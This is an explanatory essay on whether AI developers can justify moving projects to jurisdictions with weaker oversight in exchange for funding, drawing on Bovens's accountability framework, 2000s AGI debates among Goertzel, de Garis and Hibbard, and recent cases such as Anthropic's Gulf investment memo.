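# Whether moving an AI project to a place with weaker oversight can be justified by the funding it brings

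## What does it mean to move an AI project to a place with weaker oversight?

Countries compete for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some offer money, electricity or computing capacity that a developer cannot find at home. Some of these offers come from places where regulators, courts, journalists and employees have less power over companies. In the 2000s, people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks a person can, were already arguing about whether a developer could justify accepting such an offer.

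Suppose a company has a design its researchers believe in and enough money for eight months. Investors at home have turned it down, but a foreign government offers to pay for salaries, computers and power for ten years if the company moves there. The founders think their system could do great good, but that a mistake in building it could do great harm. In the new country, no newspaper would investigate them, and no court would readily rule against a project the government has adopted.

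Real offers are usually messier than this, because a project has parts and the parts can move one at a time.

### The parts that can move

Moving an AI project can mean moving the company's legal seat, its researchers, the computers that train its models, the model weights or the ownership. Each gives the host country a different kind of power over the project.

A company's legal seat is the place where it is registered. The company law there determines what duties the directors owe, and to whom, and what the company must publish. A company can move its seat while almost all its staff stay where they are. Langdock, a German AI start-up, had its parent company in the United States until 2026, when it moved its legal headquarters to Germany. The move cost millions, according to Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026).

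Researchers who move become subject to the host's visa rules, employment law and police. They can also move without the rest of the project. Google gathered its AI leadership in California in 2026, and some London staff left, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The company's seat and owners did not change.

Officials in the host country can inspect an AI project's computers, cut them off from the grid or seize them. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) argues that a state with AI computers on its soil is better placed to impose its rules than one that must enforce its laws abroad. But the host usually shares legal authority with other states, because international law lets a state claim authority both over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies,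 wherever they act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 48% by investment value, so Washington has a legal claim on a good deal of hardware in other countries. The paper adds that actual control depends on whether a government can enforce its claim and whether the company cooperates.

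Where a company trains a model can determine whether a country's law applies to the training, as a British lawsuit shows. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for copying its pictures during training. Getty had no direct proof that the training took place in Britain and inferred it from facts such as Stability's British registration and developers, according to Bird & Bird's *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, an account by the firm that acted for Stability. By the trial Getty accepted that no evidence placed the training in Britain and dropped those claims, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, a summary of the High Court's November 2025 ruling. The training therefore stayed out of reach of British copyright law, even though Stability was registered and had staff in Britain.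 Getty took the rest of the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes. Copyright is unusually tied to territory, so the lesson does not carry over to every law.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Unlike the other parts of a project, such as a building that a government can seize and later return, weights can't be taken back once someone has copied them. Weights may also end up in a country where no training took place, since a company that serves users from a local data centre has to keep a copy there.

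Finally, ownership gives the host votes, perhaps board seats, and the power to withhold the next payment. The project doesn't have to move. Uber, the ride-hailing company, for example, raised $3.5 billion from a Saudi fund in 2016 and stayed in San Francisco.

Public argument often conflates taking money from a country, placing computers there, and moving the whole project there. The big data centres planned in the Gulf states are mostly a case of placing computers, since the American companies expected to use them keep their legal seats and most of their researchers at home. Manus, an AI start-up that moved its base and core staff from China to Singapore, comes closer to a whole move. Governments also try to attract smaller parts of a company's business. British officials drew up proposals for Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, that included a larger London office and a second stock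 listing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. As described there, the proposals would leave the company's computers and legal seat where they are.

### What counts as oversight

Oversight is the power of outsiders to see what a project does and to correct, stop or punish it. This definition borrows from work on public administration. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into the same steps.

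Bovens argues that publishing information is not enough for accountability, because there may be no one reading it who has the power to respond. A developer that releases long safety reports in a country where no one can act on them has informed outsiders but has not become accountable to them. He also insists that the forum must be able to impose sanctions, even if it never does, since otherwise explaining oneself to it is only a courtesy.

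Oversight has to cover more than accountability as Bovens describes it, in which an actor answers for what it has already done. When a system might cause irreparable damage, the ability to halt a training run beforehand may matter more than any fine afterwards. Oversight therefore includes correction as a separate step between seeing what a project does and punishing it.

Bovens sorts accountability by forum, and he had public bodies in mind. Adapted to a private AI project, his scheme gives four kinds:

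- Regulatory accountability runs to officials with power over the project, such as an agency that can demand documents, inspect a site or forbid a release.
- Legal accountability runs to courts, where people the project has harmed can sue it and prosecutors can charge it.
- Reputational accountability runs to the press, customers, investors and campaigners, who can embarrass a company or take their business elsewhere.
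- Internal safety accountability runs to people inside the project: a safety team, a board, or engineers who can refuse to do something and tell others why. They are not outsiders in the plain sense, but they can act as a check only if the leadership cannot silence them at will.

These kinds of oversight rely on one another, as Uber's troubles in London show. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) recounts that in 2017 an engineer published a blog post about sexual harassment at the company. The same year, the New York Times revealed Greyball, software Uber had used to show a fake version of its app to officials investigating it. London's transport authority then refused to renew Uber's licence, citing Greyball among its reasons. In 2018 a court restored the licence for a shorter term than normal, after Uber had agreed to new leadership in London, a system for reporting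 alleged crimes and an independent board to oversee its British business.

Reporters saw what the company was doing, a regulator punished it, and the company accepted correction to keep trading. If the newspaper had been unable to publish, the regulator might have had the same legal powers but much less reason to use them. Pollman similarly concludes that public disapproval restrains a company only where the public can find out what the company is doing.

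### Why weaker oversight is not the same as fewer rules

It is tempting to measure a country's oversight by counting its AI laws. The count can mislead in both directions.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares how twenty places govern general-purpose AI models. Japan and Singapore rely mainly on voluntary tools, while Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have drafted broad bills with binding obligations. Those bills are not yet in force, and Japan already has independent courts, a free press, and general negligence and fraud laws that apply to AI companies, so counting AI obligations would make its oversight look weaker than it is. Singapore's AI rules are about as light as Japan's, but its press is much less free, a difference that a developer or its critics would miss if they compared only the AI rules.

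China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, and its officials enforce them. But its courts answer to the Communist Party, and its newspapers do not investigate subjects the party wants left alone. A developer there may face more AI regulation than one in Tokyo and still have no one outside the state who can expose or sue it over a project the state supports.

A country can have weak oversight even if its government has very strong control over the project, because others have little power over the project or the government. If officials in such a country want the developer to skip a safety test, they can order it to, and nobody can overrule them.

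Democratic governments also press developers to drop limits they have set for themselves. Britain approached Anthropic after the company's dispute with the US Department of Defense. Engadget reports that Anthropic refused to give up certain restrictions on its AI, and that the department cancelled its contract and designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic could contest the designation before judges who do not answer to the department, and judges have since ruled both for and against the company. Leaving a home state that applies this kind of pressure therefore does not necessarily reduce safety, because the effect depends on who besides the government can block a decision in the new place.

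### Regulatory arbitrage and other reasons to move

Critics of such moves often call them regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a location because its rules are lighter. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term to debates about offshore finance and finds little agreement on what it covers, with some writers now using it to mean any legal avoidance.

A narrower sense is more useful. Pollman quotes the legal scholar Annelise Riles, who holds that the defining feature of regulatory arbitrage is that "all relevant differences are differences of law or regulatory practice." The file-sharing service Kazaa is a very clear example. After litigation in the Netherlands, its founders sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law, so the software did the same job as before under a different legal system.

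Riles's idea suggests testing whether the developer would still move if the host state adopted the home state's rules, courts and press freedom but left its offer otherwise unchanged. If so, something other than lighter oversight is drawing it. Google's move to California passes this test easily, since the company wanted its leaders together to compete with rivals. Moves made for cheap energy or to be near customers pass too. Data centres are a mixed case. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) attributes their growth in the Middle East to fiscal incentives, low competition for land and states' efforts to diversify their economies. A tax break is a difference in law, but it costs the treasury money and doesn't change safety inspections.

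The founders with eight months of funding also pass, since they would go for the money even if the host had the strictest courts in the world. Their move is therefore not, strictly speaking, regulatory arbitrage. The weaker oversight comes with the money. Pollman notes that companies can seldom choose a single law, because each comes bundled with other laws and with a place's capital and workforce. She gives this as a reason arbitrage is less common than one might expect. In the founders' case, bundling has the opposite effect, because the capital draws them into a legal system they might never have chosen otherwise.

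A developer's motive for moving can help predict what it will do next, since founders who regret losing outside checks are more likely to build substitutes than founders who left to escape them. But the motive doesn't change how much oversight the project loses on the day it moves. The test can also miss cases where the money is available because oversight is weak. A government may be able to promise ten years of funding quickly because no parliament or auditor can question the promise.

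Generous funding does not have to come with weak oversight. Foreign universities have been recruiting American scientists by promising stable funding and academic freedom, according to Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026).

Whether a country's oversight counts as weaker depends on where the developer is starting from. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes testimony in which industry witnesses warned of founders leaving for the United States and Dubai, so for some developers the United States is the place with weaker oversight. The same article reports a warning by OpenAI that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Companies use that prediction to argue against rules at home, so the possibility of moving has some influence even if no one moves. A developer that leaves may also remain subject to the rules it left behind.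 The European Union's AI Act applies to providers abroad when they intend their systems' output to be used in the Union. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes this provision, which lawmakers wrote to prevent circumvention.

### The argument for moving, premise by premise

The founders' case for accepting the offer can be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. More money would make the project progress faster.
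2. Faster progress by this project would be good.
3. The oversight lost in the move is small, or the project can replace it.
4. There is no acceptable way to get the money without moving.
5. So the move is justified.

People everywhere would bear the risk of a serious mistake, but they have no say in the negotiation. To be justified, the move must therefore do more than benefit the founders, and the argument for it must be one that those people could accept too.

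Premise 1 is less certain than it looks because it depends on what is holding the particular project back. Money does little for a team that mainly lacks an idea. Premise 2 is about *this* project, and a person can believe that AI will benefit the world and still doubt that these founders should be the ones to hurry. Defenders of the premise usually argue that if rivals will build the system anyway, it is better for careful people to build it first. The related replaceability argument is that refusing the offer changes nothing because someone else will accept it. This shows only that staying may achieve less than it seems to, not that the move is good.

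The conclusion follows only if the loss in premise 3 is small relative to the benefit claimed in premises 1 and 2, which requires some way of weighing the two. The second half of premise 3 raises a different issue, because the developer or its host may be able to remove a safeguard that the developer sets up for itself. Premise 4 is needed because a move can be unjustified even when its benefit is larger than the loss. If the founders could take the foreign money and stay where they are, or place only their computers abroad, they would have no reason to move the whole project.

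The premises also depend on one another. Whether faster progress is good depends partly on whether anyone could stop the project if it went wrong, so a large loss of oversight under premise 3 also weakens premise 2. Refuting one premise does not show that the move is wrong, however, because a large enough benefit might still justify a heavy loss of oversight. The founders would then need a different argument, one that estimates at least roughly how large the benefit and the loss are. The questions that follow examine the premises, beginning with the AGI developers who first argued over such a move.

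## What did AGI developers argue about moving for money in the 2000s?

AGI developers in the 2000s readily accepted the first premise of the case for moving, that more money would speed up the work, because they had so little of it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, had already seen his company Webmind fail. It employed up to 130 people, ran out of money in the dot-com crash and closed on 2 April 2001 (Goertzel, 2001). His next company, Novamente, was much smaller, and he spent years looking for someone to pay for its research.

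### A field with almost no money

In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, a December 2004 message to the SL4 mailing list on superintelligent AI, Goertzel wrote that Novamente got its money from a little research funding and from products that used parts of its system for narrow commercial tasks. "This is not the right way to build a thinking machine," he complained. He wanted a small group of programmers and scientists to work on AGI full time.

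With the message, he forwarded an appeal from his colleague David Hart, who hoped to raise $80,000 through a related nonprofit. The money would pay for the next milestone, due by the end of 2005, which was a version of Novamente that could control a body in a simulated world and talk to others there. Hart was also looking for programmers, some of them unpaid. The two men planned to make the system impressive enough to attract larger sums, and neither proposed going abroad.

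Novamente had a team of 15 programmers and scientists and more than 20 consulting contracts with companies and governments, according to Goertzel's CV (2021). But its customers had a large influence on what the team built. Goertzel (2010) estimated that October that about 40% of his AGI design existed in code, depending on how one measured it, and admitted that his team had chosen those parts largely for their use in Novamente's commercial projects. This supports the first premise better than a general complaint about lack of funding does, because it shows how a shortage of money can change what a project builds as well as how fast.

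Goertzel also gave evidence for the other side. In the same 2010 post, he wrote that the slow years had given him and his colleagues time to improve the design. In an undated interview with Nason, in *Ben Goertzel*, he said that most earlier AGI projects had gone wrong for purely conceptual reasons, not for lack of hardware or funding. He believed his own design was sound, though few funders agreed. In the 2004 message, he called Novamente the only likely-looking solution that, as far as he knew, anyone had proposed in detail.

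### De Garis goes to China

Hugo de Garis, who built "artificial brains", large assemblies of small neural networks, moved from Utah State University to Wuhan University in 2006. He had also worked in Japan and Belgium. Nason interviewed him the following year (*Hugo de Garis*, 2007).

His reasons were mostly about how American universities pay for research. He complained that they would hire only professors who had proved good at raising grants, and that many then took 40, 50 or even 60% of the grant money for overheads. He expected European professors in the United States to leave for China if it offered them better salaries and less hunting for grants. He had also lost an earlier project, which used a special machine, at $500,000 per unit, to produce his neural networks. His Japanese laboratory had paid for the machine in the late 1990s, but the work stopped in 2001, when his new employer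 and funder, a Brussels laboratory, went bankrupt.

De Garis regretted that China censored books and the internet, and he thought Western researchers would not come in large numbers until it had free speech and democratic institutions. He would presumably have taken the same terms from a freer country, so he was not moving to get lighter oversight. He calculated from the worldwide spread of democracy that China would become democratic in 10 to 15 years, but that period ended in 2022 without any such change. A developer who accepts weak oversight because he expects it to improve is relying on a forecast that may be wrong, as De Garis's was.

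De Garis predicted that people would fight a war over whether to build "artilects", machines with abilities vastly above the human level, and that billions would die in it. When Nason asked why he continued, he answered from the standpoint of a strong "Cosmist", someone who values creating such machines above the survival of the human species. People who would bear that risk could hardly accept this as a justification. His views were not a secret from his Chinese hosts. A Chinese version of his book about the war came out in 2007, the year before his largest Chinese grant began.

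That grant paid for the China Brain Project at Xiamen University. Wood (2009), in *The China Brain project and the future of industry*, quotes the plan, which budgeted 10.5 million renminbi for 20 people over four years, from 2008 to 2011. This was about $1.5 million at the time, or roughly $19,000 per person per year, including equipment. The sum was modest for a laboratory but about nineteen times what Hart had asked for in 2004.

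The method was to build many small networks and join them. Each network, or module, would do one simple thing, such as recognise a particular face or lift a robot's arm. A computer with special hardware would produce the modules by artificial evolution, which means trying many candidate networks, keeping the ones that do the task best, varying them and trying again. Team members called brain architects would then connect the finished modules. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009), a report co-written by Goertzel on the first six months, gave the target as 10,000 to 50,000 modules controlling hundreds of behaviours of a two-legged robot.

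De Garis also had commercial and national hopes for it. According to the plan, artificial brains for household robots would be the world's biggest industry by about 2030, and China should aim to dominate it. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, someone at an AGI conference in Virginia posted that American AI programmes might move to China to work with him. Wood thought such a move could become one of the downturn's most significant unforeseen consequences. The idea reminded one of his readers of the excitement over Japan's national computing project in the 1980s, which had also promised thinking machines.

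The project's known output consists of papers: the six-month report, a survey by de Garis, Shuo and colleagues (2010), *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part I*, and a chapter on the project's method by de Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011), in *The China Brain Project*. De Garis retired in 2010, a year before the project was due to end, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia.

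De Garis's earlier record might have made a funder cautious. Broderick (1996), in *de Garis brain project*, quotes him as expecting to meet his 2001 deadline for an artificial brain with a billion neurons. In China he had money, colleagues and much cheaper equipment (a $1,500 circuit board instead of the $500,000 machine). But he still had no demonstration that thousands of separately evolved networks would produce intelligence when wired together, and a grant could not guarantee one.

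### Goertzel's case for China

Goertzel spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009, organising a summer school on AGI and working with de Garis's laboratory. He went partly to find out whether de Garis's stories about the country's potential were true. In *Will China Build AGI First?*, a blog post from that July, Goertzel (2009) concluded that de Garis was probably right. He thought the work could advance much faster there than elsewhere if a moderate number of AGI researchers, Chinese and Western, took up the opportunities.

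Several of his reasons concerned money. China's economy was still growing while others shrank. Its funding bodies had no special prejudice against AI, since the country had never been through an "AI winter", a period in which disappointed funders abandon the field. Educated labour was cheap, so foreign donations would pay for more work. The central government could also quickly direct enormous resources to a technology it valued. He added that students worked long hours and learned mathematics and algorithms well, and that the state wanted to display its technological strength.

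The obstacles he listed were mostly about how people worked together. Universities taught narrow disciplines, while AGI needed many. China had little experience in managing complex, fast-changing software projects. In many workplaces people did not feel free to share new ideas or criticize those of others, especially people of higher status. Restrictions on travel and websites cut researchers off from colleagues abroad.

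Goertzel's remedy was to bring in foreign experts, who would know how to run research groups with little hierarchy. He thought they could also get away with disrupting established habits more easily than Chinese colleagues could. But he expected recruiting to be hard, because salaries were low by international standards, spouses might not find work, and researchers feared for their careers at universities without an international name. Some were also put off by the system of government, and he noted that his own blog was blocked in China. He was considering moving there, or more likely spending one semester a year. He found his funding talks with Chinese universities more confusing than similar talks in the United States would have been.

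Goertzel judged all of this by its effect on progress, but two of the items also matter for oversight. The central government was quick with money partly because few people could object. In some workplaces, junior researchers did not dare to tell senior ones that an idea was flawed, and they might also keep quiet about a danger. He saw this silence as a management problem that the right personalities could overcome. In an AGI project it would also weaken internal accountability for safety, and outsiders who might make up for that had less power in China than in the United States.

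Only after making the case for speed did he turn to risk. Was he worried, as a citizen of the United States and Brazil, that China might get ahead? "Not really," he wrote. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. The danger is that some government takes control of the first AGI for its own narrow ends.
2. That danger exists in every country, so researchers have to work around it wherever they are.
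3. If a project publishes its code and researchers around the world understand it, no government will own the result exclusively.
4. Therefore the location of the team matters little.

He had put this into practice in Xiamen, where the cognitive part of the system was to come from OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's software. He insisted that all his joint work with the laboratory also be open source, and reported that the university had no problem with that. The young Chinese people he had met also reassured him, because they would be doing most of the work and he found their outlook modern and international. He conceded that openness could not guarantee safety, but thought that nothing else could either.

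The argument is strongest as a reply to nationalism and weaker as a reply to worries about oversight. Someone who objects to AGI in China only because China would own it has less reason to object if anyone can download it. But the third step covers who has the code and leaves out who could make the team stop, which matters more if the main danger is a mistake. The university had agreed to publication, but it or the government above it could withdraw that permission.

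### What his readers objected

Some of these gaps came up in the comments under the essay. A reader called TransAlchemy praised the attempt to keep AGI out of the hands of governments but feared the alternative more, because Goertzel was in effect letting the internet raise it. Goertzel replied that trusting the right elite group to develop AGI in secret was like believing the best government is a benevolent dictatorship. This is a fair point against secrecy, but TransAlchemy had not asked for secrecy and had said both routes had pitfalls.

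Another reader, whom Goertzel addressed as Stefan, had lived in China for most of 25 years and had run operations for an IT outsourcing company there. He disputed the premise about progress, saying that good programmers were exceedingly hard to find and that creativity was a big weakness. Goertzel replied that he too had at first thought the students he worked with in Wuhan and Xiamen lacked creativity, but had then found that they had plenty of ideas and were shy about sharing them. He suggested that Stefan had met a different group, because Chinese universities taught software engineering separately from computer science. Goertzel's four weeks with selected research students are thin evidence against Stefan's much longer experience, though Stefan's was in commercial work rather than research.

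The most relevant objection came from a reader who signed as Adam, who asked whether the China Brain Project had any plan for making its AI friendly. He also said he was a little scared of the Chinese government's secrecy, and asked whether it bothered Goertzel that the first AGI might arrive under less open conditions. Goertzel replied that OpenCog would use a framework for motivation and emotion, though it provided no absolute guarantees. He wrote that he did not care for some aspects of the Chinese government, or of the American government, but that he was "not that concerned" about where the core programmers were, given open code and a diverse international community that understood it.

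That answer treats the two governments as comparable because both have faults. But Adam had asked about secrecy, and the two countries differed in who else could find out what a project was doing and object to it. Goertzel's reply works only while the openness lasts, and Adam was asking what would happen if it ended.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had set out a very different view six years earlier on the same mailing lists. He was arguing with the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped found to ensure that superintelligent AI would be "friendly". In its guidelines, the institute played down government regulation, reasoning that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem well.

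Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that the researchers would not get to decide. Wealthy organisations would obtain their ideas through publication, employment or sale, or a government would seize them. The most powerful systems would run on computers worth billions of dollars, and the owners would set the goals. A corporation would pursue profit, and a government would pursue political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement and an agency to monitor AI development could force these owners to serve everyone.

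Hibbard's reasoning applies directly to relocation, though he was not writing about it. If whoever pays for the computers determines what the system is for, then a founder's good intentions do little to protect the public after a move, and the character of the host matters a great deal. Publishing the code does not fully solve this problem, because the owner of the biggest computers can run it with its own goals. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued that openness would discourage corruption and let many people look for errors, but he wanted it combined with regulation.

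A few weeks after the critique, Hibbard (2003) considered in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* whether someone might build the first intelligent machines in secret. He thought the secret probably wouldn't last, because the work would happen in "a wealthy and open society like the U.S.," where there are many whistleblowers and exciting news gets out. That reasoning does not apply to a project that moves to a country where employees cannot safely talk to reporters and reporters cannot safely print what they hear.

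Hibbard himself raised the objection that some countries might not regulate AI even if most did, and he called this "a disturbing problem." His first reply was that non-democracies were gradually disappearing and democracies were learning to work together. De Garis relied on the same trend towards democracy when he moved to China. Hibbard's second reply was that democracies were richer, so they might build safe AI before anyone else could build the unsafe kind. This assumes that the money stays in democratic countries, and by 2009 Goertzel was describing a case in which it did not.

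Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds. Hibbard (2003) offered a draft. Under it, any machine that learns and can perform more than a set number of operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, judged from faces, voices and body language. His guess for the limit was 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which a single high-end AI chip can now reach. A government project, perhaps alongside licensed private ones, would develop such machines, and inspectors would review every design. Chips could be made to stop working in large clusters that lacked a certificate. Police would look for unusual computing resources and cultivate informers, and an international body like the one for nuclear energy would coordinate inspections.

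Much of this scheme relies on illegal projects having to conceal their computers, staff and network use, which Hibbard argued would make them lose ground to legal ones. But a project backed by its host government would not have to hide from the local police. Hibbard came close to this case with a "wild card" in which Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStations and hires brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote province of Kazakhstan. He conceded that no plan could meet every contingency. His best answer was treaties, which bind only the states that join them. He returned to the subject in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006), where he complained that a conference on the future of AI had no speaker in favour of regulation.

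In the 2003 discussion, which Hibbard quoted, Goertzel had identified the speed of AI takeoff as a crux. In a "soft takeoff", AI approaches and passes human ability gradually, and regulators have time to act. In a "hard takeoff", a system improves itself so fast that nobody outside can respond. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the very rapid stage, while Goertzel expected something "semi-hard". Someone who believes in a hard takeoff will see less value in any country's regulators, so moving away from them will seem like less of a loss. Even then, oversight could matter before the takeoff begins, while a safety agency or a worried employee can still stop a careless project.

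### The Singularity Institute and its research director

By 2010 Goertzel held posts on both sides of the argument. He had become the Singularity Institute's director of research and was also working with the laboratory in Xiamen. Goertzel (2010) recalled that the institute and Novamente had jointly provided the first money for OpenCog in 2008.

A commenter on LessWrong, a rationality forum with close ties to the institute, asked how the institute could persuade anyone to give up building an AGI when its own research director was essentially helping the Chinese government to build one. The commenter had also found a January 2005 remark by Yudkowsky that everyone would die if Novamente ever succeeded, and asked how that dispute had ended.

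Yudkowsky said that he and Goertzel were each convinced the other was mostly harmless. Asked whether the Chinese money had changed his mind, he said de Garis was about a hundred times more harmless still. When someone asked how much of this harmlessness came from sane thinking and how much from inability, the reply was that all of it came from inability.

Other commenters were not satisfied. They worried that Goertzel might help other people find funding, partly on the strength of his position at the institute, and they questioned whether it was harmless for the institute to appear not to take the risk seriously. Someone suggested that the post might instead reduce the funding he obtained for dangerous projects. Nobody in the exchange had much evidence for either guess.

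Neither project produced AGI, so Yudkowsky's estimate of their abilities has held up. But a developer cannot justify moving by arguing that the project is harmless because it will fail. The case for moving depends on the money making the project succeed, and success would make the missing oversight dangerous. The defence also did not answer the commenter's question about setting an example. Others are less likely to listen to an organisation's calls for restraint if its own staff are accepting a government's help to go faster.

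Some people who were worried about AI risk later considered leaving the United States. A 2016 list by alexei, *Our community should relocate to a country other than the US*, collected claims for and against moving the AI safety community, with Japan and Iceland as candidates. One claim for moving was that science is easier in countries with fewer regulations. Two of the claims against moving were that the community would lose influence without a strong presence in places like the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the benefits might not come before AGI.

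### From Xiamen to Hong Kong

After de Garis retired, Goertzel announced that he would take over the Xiamen laboratory once the paperwork went through. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, an interview by Dambrot (2011), lists him as a research professor there, along with posts at half a dozen American companies and organisations. He never moved his whole project to the mainland. Novamente remained an American company and OpenCog's code was public, so China had only some of the researchers and part of the work.

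In the 2010s he moved to Hong Kong, where he worked on OpenCog at the Polytechnic University and became chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made the humanoid robot Sophia. Hong Kong then had much freer newspapers and more independent courts than the mainland, so he gave up less oversight than de Garis had by moving to Wuhan. The public funding was also better than any he had found at home. Mycroft found in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong* that he secured at least HK$8.9 million (about $1.14 million) in government grants.

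To get a grant from Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Fund, a project needed an industry sponsor to pay 10% of its cost, according to Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants*. Every dollar of sponsorship therefore brought in nine from the government, as Goertzel explained to The Beachcomber in *After Epstein* (2026). For three projects at the university, the sponsor was Goertzel's company, Novamente. Much of its share came from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had gone to jail in 2008 for sex offences, one of which involved a minor. Between 2010 and 2015 he gave at least $113,000, which reached Novamente through an American nonprofit.

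A matching requirement can act as a check on public spending, because an outside company that puts in its own money has presumably found the project worthwhile. Here Goertzel owned the sponsoring company and the money came from Epstein, who gave it, in Goertzel's words, "without a lot of paperwork or strings attached," so the requirement was met without an outside company assessing the project. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel lists donations of $20,000, $45,000 and $35,000 for the matching requirement from 2013 to 2015. He writes that Epstein never tried to control the research, that he himself failed to do due diligence, and that he deeply regrets the connection. Mycroft reports no evidence linking Goertzel to Epstein's crimes.

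Goertzel blames the episode partly on how hard it was to pay for AGI research, which had led him to approach hundreds of sources and deal with each as hastily as he could. This is plausible, and it should worry anyone considering a move for money, because the pressure that makes a developer willing to relocate also makes it a poor judge of its funders. With two grants running in 2014, he expected to have ten programmers working on OpenCog in Hong Kong, close to the full-time group he had wanted ten years earlier. They did not produce AGI, and he has since returned to the United States. The source of the matching money became widely known only in 2026, after the US Justice Department released Epstein's files and a Hong Kong newspaper reviewed nearly 800 pages of them.

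## What does the extra money buy, and must a project move to get it?

In 2010 Goertzel worked out what it would take to build his AGI design at full speed. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five people to make the software run efficiently across many machines, and ten more to work on a robot and a virtual world for the system to learn in. With support staff and the project's leaders, the team came to 33. At $130,000 per person including overheads, they would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. He bet that five years of this work, at $25 million in all, would produce an "AGI toddler".

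Staff made up about six-sevenths of the budget, so location greatly affected the cost. Goertzel thought he could do the work for $13 million in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China, or for $10 million if he relied less on Americans. He didn't expect to save more because people he brought from rich countries would still have bills at home and families to visit. Some of his staff would refuse to leave the United States, which he expected to reduce the project's productivity slightly.

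For a team like this, moving roughly doubles what each dollar buys, even if the host adds no money. But the lower price did not bring Goertzel a funder. He had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford the full sum, and he believed many would have paid if they had been confident of success. He thought only an amazing demonstration would convince them, and he could not easily build one without the money. A government willing to bet on an unproven design could have funded him without that demonstration. De Garis got a Chinese grant this way on a small scale, but he did not produce the brain he had promised.

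### What a frontier developer pays for

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, have far larger budgets. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, the company spends the equivalent of Goertzel's entire five-year budget in under six hours. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

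Frontier AI developers may spend only a small part of their compute budgets on training the models people use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. Extra money at the frontier therefore largely buys more attempts to find out what works. Epoch points out that a competitor who learns what works from the leader could reach the same result for a fraction of the cost.

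Cheap Gulf energy would save an AI developer relatively little, because energy is a small part of the cost. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that hardware accounted for 47–67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, research staff for 29–49% and energy for only 2–6%. Its more recent figures put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about the output of a large nuclear reactor, at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A host that paid every operating cost for ten years would save the developer $9 billion, less than a quarter of the price of building the site.

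The useful thing a host can offer is power that is available soon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that a site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment on order isn't interchangeable with empty land. If a government could connect a gigawatt of power one year sooner than an American utility could, the developer would save time even if the electricity cost the same.

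So moving to a cheaper country helps a frontier developer's budget less than it would have helped Goertzel's. Researchers there may accept lower pay, but the developer still has to buy the same chips. The main financial attraction of a rich host is the extra capital it can invest.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a Slack message, which WIRED obtained and reported, that the company planned to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money a year earlier over national security concerns, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*.

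Amodei put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He admitted that taking the money would probably enrich dictators, which he was not thrilled about, but he thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

He was willing for Anthropic to accept a narrow, purely financial investment from the Gulf, which he hoped would give the investors no leverage over the company. But he still opposed large training clusters in the region, for the same reason that he opposed selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. He argued that AI was likely to become the most powerful technology in the world, and that authoritarian governments that controlled part of its supply chain could use it to gain military dominance or a hold over democracies.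 He was happy to sell Anthropic's services in the region, provided the company built no data centres there and enforced its usage rules.

The line makes sense given what each arrangement lets a host do, since a minority shareholder cannot cut the power to a training run.

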